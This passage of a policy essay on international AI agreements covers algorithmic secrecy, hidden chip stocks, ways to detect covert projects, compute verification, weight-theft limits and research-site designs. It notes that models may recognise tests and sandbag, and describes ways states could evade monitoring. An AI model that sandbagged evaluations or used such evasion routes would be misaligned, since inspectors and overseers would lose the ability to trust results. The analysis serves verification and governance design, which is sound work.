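The American government released an official account of the atomic bomb project, the Smyth Report, days after bombing Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical details, which the report omitted. His critics thought that knowing the general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin thinks they were mostly right. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. A laboratory that announces a large reduction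 in compute but hides the method may also reveal more than it expects.

A stolen AI method might be useful sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce plutonium, whereas a programme that already has chips could test a new training method in days or weeks. Spies would find it harder to steal experienced researchers' judgement about which ideas are worth trying. But that judgement would move with the researchers if they left, and careless security can drive them away. During the Cold War the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven accusations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

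### How much delay secrecy might buy

A reasonable guess is that a capable state would take three to twelve months to obtain or match a method that a leading laboratory uses under ordinary corporate security. The low end fits the arrival of R1 and Epoch AI's average. The high end allows for the weaknesses of public tests and for the longer time open developers took to match GPT-4. If the guess is right, holding papers back for six months, as DeepMind reportedly does with some of its work, may delay such a state by less than six months.

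The guess could be too long or too short. The delay is zero if spies already have the method, but it could be two or three years if only one or two laboratories know it, they strictly limit which staff can see it, and outsiders can't infer it from their products. Complicated engineering and private data should stay secret longer than a short formula. A covert programme without an intelligence service's help might have to wait until someone publishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists the protection of algorithmic secrets as an open research question.

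Even a short delay has some value at the rates of progress considered earlier. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a programme that learns every new method four months late needs about 1.4 times as much compute as one that learns them immediately, and a programme a year behind needs three times as much. If it falls tenfold a year, the multiples are 2.2 and 10. These multiples apply only if every laboratory keeps every important method secret for that long. A laboratory that withholds a single paper delays only the reduction in compute described in that paper.

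## What a covert programme could achieve with hidden chips

A covert programme that learns every new method within months still needs chips, electricity and people who can train large models. Publication supplies the methods, and sometimes code, data and model weights. It also lets a programme manage with less talented researchers, since more people can apply a method than invent one. But publication supplies no chips or power, so what a programme could achieve depends heavily on how many chips a state could hide.

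The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Developers publish their methods but keep their weights private. The deal restrains algorithmic progress, so AI improves mainly because developers add chips. In one branch, China agrees to the deal and then cheats.

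### How many chips could stay hidden

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that the group behind the Plan A scenario expects governments to be able to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so he is not an independent judge. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide. Governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC.

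The forecasters estimated the remainder by imagining a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and a competent American effort to stop it. They are 80 per cent confident that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The 98.5 per cent figure leaves a remainder of 1.5 per cent, which is close to the pessimistic end of their range.

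The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which would make the hidden stock between 200,000 and 2.8 million. One reader quoted the group's median as 1.5 million. A member of the group did not dispute this, but pointed out that the figure does not account for the chance of detection. The branch in which China cheats uses a hidden stock of about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the world total.

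The world total agrees with the group's earlier work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year, which implies about 240 million by January 2029. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, says that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Both sources come from the same forecasters, so neither is an independent check.

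Public records are much less complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million, or 78 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think researchers could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

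Governments could do better than this by demanding sales records that companies don't publish. But American inspectors would depend largely on Chinese records for chips made in Chinese factories.

Another reason for caution is that smugglers have probably already evaded American export controls with a stock of chips as large as the one in the scenario. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000.

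Under a treaty, inspectors would find some of those chips, since many may be in commercial data centres that they would visit. But 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the worldwide count, if the two counts are comparable, and the same share of 200 million would be 6 million. The lower estimates depend heavily on the assumption that American enforcement is competent.

For a deal around 2030, a hidden stock of 500,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents seems a reasonable planning assumption, though the stock could be several times larger if enforcement is poor. This assumption applies only to a state that starts with a great many chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter could not think of any country besides the United States and China that could hide even 100,000.

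### Why the scenario allows more than ten years

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is enough for 63 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a programme of this size could easily break a cap at that level. Yet in the scenario, the hidden project would take until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until 2044 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Alexander estimates that the work would take "somewhere north of a decade".

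One reader was baffled that the hidden project takes more than ten years, even though the deal's transparency rules let it read nearly every new method. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in a branch where countries race instead. Without the deal, the same work would have taken about a year. The reader also asked why the project would start so far back if advanced AI was already widespread, and whether it would have much left to do.

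A member of the group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The member accepted that leaked methods matter. Limiting such leaks is one of the main reasons Plan A calls for declared developers to advance by adding chips instead of improving algorithms.

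The reply is right that "a year's work" is misleading, because the phrase refers to a year's work on 100 million chips. The hidden project has 1/200 as many, so it would need 200 years to do the same work if progress were proportional to compute and the project learned nothing from anyone else.

The scenario's estimate of about 13 years already assumes that something makes up for most of the project's 200-fold shortage of chips. This could be published methods or diminishing returns to compute, since research teams duplicate each other's work and try the most promising experiments first. If progress rose with the square root of compute, the project would need about 14 years. The square root is an illustration, not the group's own model.

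The objection is stronger if declared developers publish a complete recipe. The project then doesn't have to repeat their experiments, successful or failed, and needs only enough compute for the final training run. Suppose the run takes *G* times as much compute as the hidden chips can supply in a year. The project can fit the run into a single year after ln(*G*)/ln(*r*) years, by the same formula that gives the life of a compute threshold. A *G* of 200 would be extreme at the start of the deal, because the run would occupy every research chip in the world for a year.

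| Compute needed, relative to a year on the hidden chips (*G*) | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 50 | 9.6 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 200 | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |

The run would take one more year. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the project had access to all of them, it would need less than six years even in the extreme case. The scenario's longer estimate is plausible only if the deal greatly slows algorithmic progress, if important methods don't reach the project, or if declared developers later do much larger runs that the project has to match.

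People disagree about whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on *AI 2040* imagines an overworked American agency arguing with foreign regulators about which papers disclosed too little, and doubts that such a system could do better than halve the pace. If each improvement took twice as long, a threefold rate would fall to an *r* of about 1.7, and the run in the extreme case would start after 9.6 years. Halving a tenfold rate in the same way would delay the start by only 4.6 years.

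The size of the hidden stock matters less than the rate of progress. If the project had 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000, it would save one year at *r* = 3 and 2.7 years at *r* = 1.5.

Hardware failure could matter more. The same commenter believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that cannot get replacements would run out of working chips long before 2043 and could not last for the longer times in the table.

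The objection shows that a decade is not a safe assumption for a deal that lets algorithmic progress continue at its present rate. But the reply shows that even full access to published methods doesn't reduce the time to one year. Without a good estimate of the compute the dangerous system would need, a range of three to fifteen years seems as precise as the evidence allows.

The scenario also puts the hidden project's chance of success at less than 10 per cent, because it has to both avoid detection and progress fast enough. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the group as concluding that cheating would not be worthwhile, but disagrees because China might value a deal that slows the United States even if its own secret project failed. The reader has a point, but the deal would slow the United States whether or not China cheated, so the hidden project is worth adding only if its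 chance of success outweighs the risk of exposure.

A longer and stricter halt could make cheating more attractive. One commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion proposed destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where declared projects keep advancing, but might give it a large one if everyone else had stopped. By 2040 the hidden project might have improved its methods 10- or 100-fold. The commenter thought spies had an over 70 per cent chance of discovering such a project, and expected the other powers to bomb it. The author said the outcome was not obvious.

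### How governments could find a hidden project

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, eight of them aimed at hidden projects. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best, and both work better because few people can do this research.

The count ranges from thousands of people, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and AI chip company employee. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. Intelligence agencies could keep track of where many of these people work, and inspectors could interview some of them. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. But the threat of prison would do little to stop researchers whose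 government had ordered them to take part.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | The existence, purpose and location of a project | Staff may fear for themselves or their families |
| Intelligence agencies | Recruitment, chip rentals and private communications | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Supply records | Who bought the chips | An owner is not a location, and smuggled chips leave few records |
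| Interviews | Contradictions in what researchers and officials say | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| Searches and inspections | Chips, code, notes and records of experiments | Inspectors must first know where to look |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites resemble ordinary businesses |

Most of these methods have precedents. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them.

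The precedent for surprise inspections is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so. Scher does not explain why, but a government might hesitate to make an accusation it could not prove, or to invite a similar demand in return. If states are reluctant to use such a right, it would do less to deter a covert programme than the treaty's wording suggests.

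Physical searches work best against large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above that size in its sample, but missed all four below it. Small data centres have no distinctive cooling equipment, and their electricity use is similar to that of many other businesses.

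Running 500,000 H100s would take about 500 megawatts. A single site that size would be very hard to hide, while many smaller sites would need more buildings, suppliers and staff, giving whistleblowers and spies more chances to expose them. Koopmanschap and Barten still think governments could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their estimate that satellites could miss sites with fewer than 10,000 chips rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

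The chance of detection also rises with time. Suppose that 500 people work on a project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 39 per cent in the first year and more than 99 per cent over ten years. If each person's annual chance is only 0.01 per cent, the ten-year chance falls to 39 per cent. These rates are invented, and people in the same project don't decide independently, but the example shows how much a project's length can affect its risk of exposure. A published method that shortens the project from ten years to three also removes seven years in which someone might expose it.

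Small-scale research would probably escape all these methods, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s. The programme's large training run would be easier to detect, whether it uses hidden chips or tries to borrow chips at a declared site.

### When AI systems can do the research

Hidden projects now need both experts and compute, but Scher argues that compute will be enough once AI systems can do the research themselves. A programme with the weights of a suitable model could run copies of it to propose ideas, write code and analyse results. It might steal those weights, and Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a determined state. The programme would then depend less on new papers, because the model could have learned the existing literature in training and could look for further methods itself.

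It would also need fewer people. If 20 people ran the project in the earlier example instead of 500, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance a year of exposing it, the chance of exposure over ten years would fall from over 99 per cent to 18 per cent. Interviews and job records would also be less useful with fewer people involved. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, since close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. But inspectors can watch only systems running on chips they know about.

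It therefore matters whether an agreement starts before or after this change. A member of the AI Futures Project would be much more worried about hidden projects if Plan A began after AI systems had automated programming, and would like it to start well before then. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but say the effect of such automation on the pace of AI development is less well understood.

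The effect depends largely on whether research would still have to wait for experiments. Scher reports that studies have reached different conclusions on this and that no public evidence settles it.

Those who expect compute to remain a bottleneck point out that researchers need experiments to judge most ideas. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains depend on scale, which supports this view. A million AI researchers waiting for the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

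Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²¹ FLOP each. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100s could run more than six million experiments of that size in a year, far more than a small human team could design or interpret. AI systems doing the research might also choose experiments better, stop unpromising ones sooner and write more efficient code. If so, a shortage of researchers limits such a project today, and automation would remove that limit.

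Economists have a standard way to describe this disagreement. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, with both set to 1 today. The rate of progress is

*P* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose that automation multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same. If *ρ* is −1, so that labour is a poor substitute for experiments, progress only doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further. If *ρ* is close to 0, progress becomes 10 times as fast. If *ρ* is 0.5, it becomes about 30 times as fast. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how people can agree that AI will automate research and still expect very different results.

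A hidden project would also need chips to run its AI researchers. Running a model takes relatively few chips, according to Scher, but running a very large number of copies would leave fewer chips for experiments. Declared developers with 200 times as many chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments, so automation alone would not let the hidden project catch up. It could catch up if an agreement stopped declared developers from doing the same research or held their models below a fixed level of capability.

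The value of withholding papers depends on the same dispute. If experiments remain the bottleneck, a hidden project can use published results to save compute that it can't easily replace, so keeping methods secret still matters. If they don't, hidden AI systems could rediscover many methods themselves. Withholding papers would then delay the project less, and governments would have to rely more on finding the chips and protecting the weights of any model that can do AI research.

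## How inspection and publication affect each other

Most of the world's AI chips would stay at declared sites, where their owners would have to show inspectors that they were following the rules. Inspectors who see more of a laboratory's work can be more certain that it is complying, but they could also take home more of its unpublished methods. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. Publication eases the trade-off, because a laboratory has little reason to hide published methods from inspectors.

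### What inspectors must confirm

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors at a declared site must confirm that the operator produced its models as it claims, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, and that the operator declared all the work its chips did.

Compute accounting means checking what a site's chips were used for. Inspectors only need to explain enough of the operations that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. A site with 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors must account for 84 per cent of that to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 98.4 per cent at a site with 500,000 chips.

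In principle, inspectors can check how much computation an operator has done using only chip counts, hours and power readings, none of which reveals a training method. But they also need to know how efficiently the chips were working. If an operator claims 30 per cent of peak speed and really gets 40, a quarter of the computation goes unreported. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given workload as an unsolved problem. An inspector would probably need details of the code to make this estimate, and laboratories keep the engineering that makes their chips efficient secret.

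Inspectors need to see much more if the agreement also restricts research. Under a simple cap on operations, they don't need to know which algorithm a laboratory uses. If some research is illegal, they must decide whether the code contains anything new, and a company's new methods are what it most wants to hide.

### Checking without seeing

As one solution, Scher suggests that an AI system could screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations and tell inspectors only about suspected violations. For example, it might report that a file contains a novel training algorithm without showing them the file. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system had checked all the code, that it was good at detecting violations, and that nobody could trick it into approving one.

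False alarms would also reveal secrets. Suppose a laboratory changes its code 1,000 times a day and the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the changes. Human inspectors would have to look at ten innocent changes a day, or more than 3,000 a year. Since the system is designed to detect novelty, these would often be the changes most worth stealing.

A laboratory could instead keep a signed record of its code for later audit. It would give inspectors a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. If inspectors became suspicious, they could ask for a particular file and check that it matched its hash.

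Naci Cankaya and colleagues have designed a version of this for a whole data centre, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' recent papers. A device on every cable into or out of the building hashes the passing data and sends the hashes to a separate location. Inspectors never see the data, but they can choose a hash and require the owner to send the same input again. If the new hash is different, something is wrong with the record.

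Random checks can be quite effective. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 per cent.

A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record could have been false from the start. Inspectors must repeat some of the work to find out what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. The laboratory would supply its code, its data and a copy of the model from partway through training. The machines would repeat the next stretch of training, and inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would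 take 1,000 H100s about a month, so the shared data centre could be fairly small.

The repeated result may not match exactly even if the laboratory is honest, because chips round their calculations and the rounding can differ between set-ups. If inspectors accept an approximate match, a dishonest laboratory can exploit the tolerance. Another paper by Cankaya shows that when inspectors know the details of the original set-up, they can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. This result covers running models and may not hold for training them.

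Some checks need no access to code. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's text output but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have built a classifier that recognises training from signs such as memory use and power consumption. Scher and Thiergart had thought this would be difficult if a state tried to disguise its work, though temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples.

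| Check | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, and statements signed by several employees | What staff are willing to say | Ready, but weak against a skilled cheat |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | How the chips are connected | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Automated code review | That a file may break the rules | Similar tools exist, but not yet one that rival states could both trust |
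| Hashes of data entering and leaving a site | Whether the records match | A published design |
| Repeating samples of work in a shared data centre | Whether the results match | Exact repetition works for running models, but the data centre is still a proposal |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computations after five years of serious effort, but not today. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024, but added that more access, such as physical inspections, can often replace missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would therefore have to give inspectors more access, and laboratories would lose more of their secrets.

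### What inspectors remember

Scher also considers placing full-time auditors inside the most capable AI organisations. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, whereas an AI treaty might place employees of a rival state inside a laboratory. Even if these auditors took no documents with them, they could remember an idea that takes only a paragraph to explain.

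In the earlier example, a method known to 20 employees had an 18 per cent chance of leaking in a year. If ten foreign inspectors also knew it, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing it to their government, the chance of a leak would rise to 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a few inspectors could undo a laboratory's efforts to limit who knows its methods.

Inspectors can't leak a method that the laboratory has already published. Publication therefore makes it easier to let inspectors in, but it also gives the method to covert programmes whose governments have no inspectors at the site. Even if one rival state is very likely to learn a method through inspection, secrecy still keeps it from everyone else.

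### How a public literature helps inspectors

Scher thinks reviewing the training runs on monitored chips for new methods would be especially valuable. A covert programme might experiment on a small hidden cluster and then try to do its main training run on a large declared one. Inspectors would require the operator to submit the run's code and would check that every relevant method in it was already known. They could automate the review to protect trade secrets. The review would not reveal a run on hidden chips, but it could stop the programme from using the largest data centres.

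To spot unfamiliar methods in a training run, inspectors need a list of known ones. If laboratories publish their research, the literature provides most of that list, and an unfamiliar method is a reason to ask questions. If they don't, an unfamiliar method might be an honest company's trade secret. Inspectors would then need a confidential register of every laboratory's methods, which would be an obvious target for spies.

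A public literature also lets outsiders check a laboratory's claims. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that the length of a run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the expected capability of the model should fit together. For an ordinary Transformer, a published rule of thumb is that training takes about 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. If a laboratory reports a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for a model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives only 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but anyone could ask what the other operations were for. Far more checks would be possible if laboratories' logs of all research were published, as some have proposed.

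Inspectors can also monitor published research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyses scientific publications. Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. It would mainly catch people who break the rules openly, such as researchers who publish forbidden work because they object to the ban. A competent covert programme would publish nothing, though the lack of publications might also attract attention.

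### When the papers stop

The best-known example of scientists withholding results comes from nuclear physics. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, tried in early 1939 to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Under his plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

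Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, feared losing credit and funding, and thought Germany would get the private papers anyway. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments.

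Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had more success in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. He chaired a committee on uranium research at the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send the committee any paper on fission before publication. The committee released harmless papers and showed the others only to a limited number of scientists. It had no legal power, but within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. After the war, the army wanted to release much of the secret research where it could do so safely, according to APS News (2024).

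Secrecy probably protected some important findings. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed after the head of their group also asked. German scientists later measured it wrongly and abandoned carbon for heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

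The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This account comes from a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The reviewer adds that it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

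Moscow had intelligence about a bomb before Flyorov inferred from the sudden lack of papers that a project existed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a spy's copy of a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence had arrived. Soviet scientists had also learned a great deal from papers that did appear. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, used research published mostly abroad to argue for military work on atomic energy. Holloway adds that a 1940 paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had wondered whether to publish it, led two Soviet physicists to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need.

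A research group's silence is evidence of secret work only if scientists normally publish. Suppose that an honest group has a 5 per cent chance of publishing nothing in a given year, and a group that has joined a covert programme has an 80 per cent chance. Silence then multiplies the odds that a group has joined such a programme by 16. If 60 per cent of honest groups publish nothing, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. With 1 group in 1,000 secretly involved, the chance that a silent group is one of them is 1.6 per cent in the first case and 0.13 per cent in the second. Even the higher figure justifies only a closer look, and a careful programme could let its researchers continue to publish harmless work. As AI companies have become more secretive, such evidence has probably lost much of its value.

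### Papers that make inspection harder

Published research can also reveal weaknesses in monitoring to a covert programme. In a paper that MIRI's *Summary* describes, Rahman simulated distributed training on groups of chips too small for regulators to track. He found that a developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. Cost alone would therefore not stop a state, though the finding doesn't show that a state could hide so many sites. Governments can learn about the problem from the paper, which proposes remedies including chip tracking and limits on unregistered hardware, but states that want to cheat can learn about it too.

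Inspectors can often repair a flaw in monitoring, for example by replacing a faulty sensor or changing a rule about unregistered chips. It therefore makes sense for researchers to report the flaw to inspectors first and publish after the repair, as they do with software flaws. If governments ignore the warning, publication may be the only way to make them act.

Papers on efficiency create a different problem for inspectors. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous model from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵, the inspectors of the 50,000-chip site must account for 98.4 per cent of its work instead of 84 per cent. A 5 per cent error in estimating how efficiently the chips ran would not have mattered before, but now it could hide three such runs. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms and distributed training may improve quickly, and design their proposals to cover small data centres as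 well as large ones.

### Testing models for unexplained gains

Inspectors could examine what a laboratory produces instead of how it works. Scher proposes that independent testers measure the capabilities of AI models during an agreement that restricts both compute and research. If neither is advancing, models should not improve much, so a clear improvement suggests that someone is breaking the rules. This could help where governments won't allow closer inspection, and the testers wouldn't need to learn how developers trained the models.

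But Scher thinks a test result could justify only further investigation. Researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from the resources that went into it, so they can't say exactly how much improvement is suspicious. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently during them. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the unsolved problems in testing. A state that trains a model in secret also won't offer it for testing.

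The signal would be weaker still under an agreement that caps compute but leaves research legal. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 2- to 50-fold a year, so even a large improvement might be legitimate. Publication would help because testers could estimate how much of a gain could come from known methods.

The testers also have to know they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

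Tests done when a model is released may come late. According to *How useful is the information you get*, a forum post about working inside AI companies, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Companies now tend to release models sooner, according to the post. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants developers to report early signs of dangerous capabilities as soon as they find them.

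### Who should see what

In 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to tell the public how they were managing risks, except where this would increase the risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also said they would share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield considers eight kinds of information that companies could share before a large training run. He sees little reason to hide who will test a model and how long they will have. For security, he suggests telling the public whether the protection is adequate and giving the details only to governments. For dates, compute and data, he weighs the commercial cost against the public benefit but doesn't set a firm rule.

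Belfield writes about home governments, but a company has more reason to fear inspectors from a rival state. On a related problem, Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American AI safety institutes should share some kinds of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

Companies shouldn't be left entirely free to choose what they disclose to each audience. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to explain how AI firms might conceal or distort evidence of risk. An agreement could set a minimum that companies must disclose to each audience.

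Rival laboratories need the least information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement signed in March 2025, according to the group's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Belfield notes that companies can reduce the risk of breaking competition law by exchanging sensitive information through a third party or a government.

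The table below gives a suggested minimum for each audience under a compute cap, assuming that inspectors may work for a rival state and that the confidential checks described above are available.

| Information | Public | Inspectors | Rival laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in large runs | Total for each run | Full accounts for each site | The public total |
| Training methods | Enough to judge whether the cap is at the right level | Whether a run uses an unknown method, with code only after an alarm | Only what is public |
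| Training data | A general description, including any biological data | Confirmation that the run used the declared data | Only what is public |
| Model weights | No access | Test results, without a copy | No access |
| Capabilities | Results and how testers got them | Early warning signs, before release | Dangerous capabilities that their own models may share |
| Security at the site | Whether it meets the required standard | Confirmation, with details only for the home government | Threats and flaws that could affect them |
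| Flaws in the monitoring | An explanation after the repair | Full details at once | Details if their own equipment is affected |

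## Open, filtered and sealed research sites

The AI Futures Project wants to prevent laboratories from publishing enough to help inspectors while keeping their best methods to themselves. Under the deal in *AI 2040*, companies would publish almost everything about how they build AI and hold back little besides the model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors listed in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would let outside groups "check the AI company's homework". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he names openness as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

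A supplement to the scenario, published in July 2026, compares this design with two more secretive ones that also let research continue. All three must let the American and Chinese governments each see how the other uses its compute without having to trust it. They must also keep the weights safe from theft by a state. The public must keep access to leading models, because the group thinks people learn more from using a model than from reading test results.

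### How an open site would work

The group calls the open design total research transparency. It divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run finished models for customers. Anyone can send them a request, but they may release only the checked output of an approved model. Companies train models and run experiments in research data centres. Each of these is a campus where several companies own and operate their own buildings, while American and Chinese auditors make sure every company logs its work.

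Suppose a researcher sends the code for a new training method to a research centre. A public database records everything that goes in, so anyone can read the code at once. After the chips run the experiment, the resulting weights go into an opaque database, along with the numbers the model computes while it runs, some of the training data and some of the settings. No one may look at these, including the company's own staff. The rest, including all the code, prompts and written reasoning of AI systems, goes into a transparent internal database, which people inside the security boundary can read directly. Someone outside can request part of it, or ask an AI system to search it and write a report. The public database records the answer as it leaves the centre.

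All this outgoing information shares a connection limited to about 1 megabyte a second. People bid for the capacity in a continuous auction, but everyone can read what the winners send out, so money affects only the order in which information leaves. The limit is meant to stop someone from sending out the weights. It would hardly delay a training method, because one megabyte holds more than 300 pages of plain text.

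*Introducing Plan A* says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but the cap of 1 megabyte a second does not guarantee that by itself. At that rate, a thief could copy out a terabyte, about the size of today's leading open models, in less than twelve days. For the theft to take twenty years, the model would have to be about 630 times as large, or the thief would have to be limited to a small part of the connection. Such a limit is plausible because everyone can see what leaves the site, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary text. If inspectors could keep disguised data below 0.1 per cent of the traffic, stealing a terabyte would take about 32 years, though at 1 per cent it would take only about three. The weights also have to be sent to the inference data centres over a much faster channel, which needs separate protection.

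Members of the public could buy time on the research chips and get the same access as company researchers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, for example, or watch its error fall during training. This would be a large change for university scientists who are short of compute, if they could pay for it.

### What changes when the site closes

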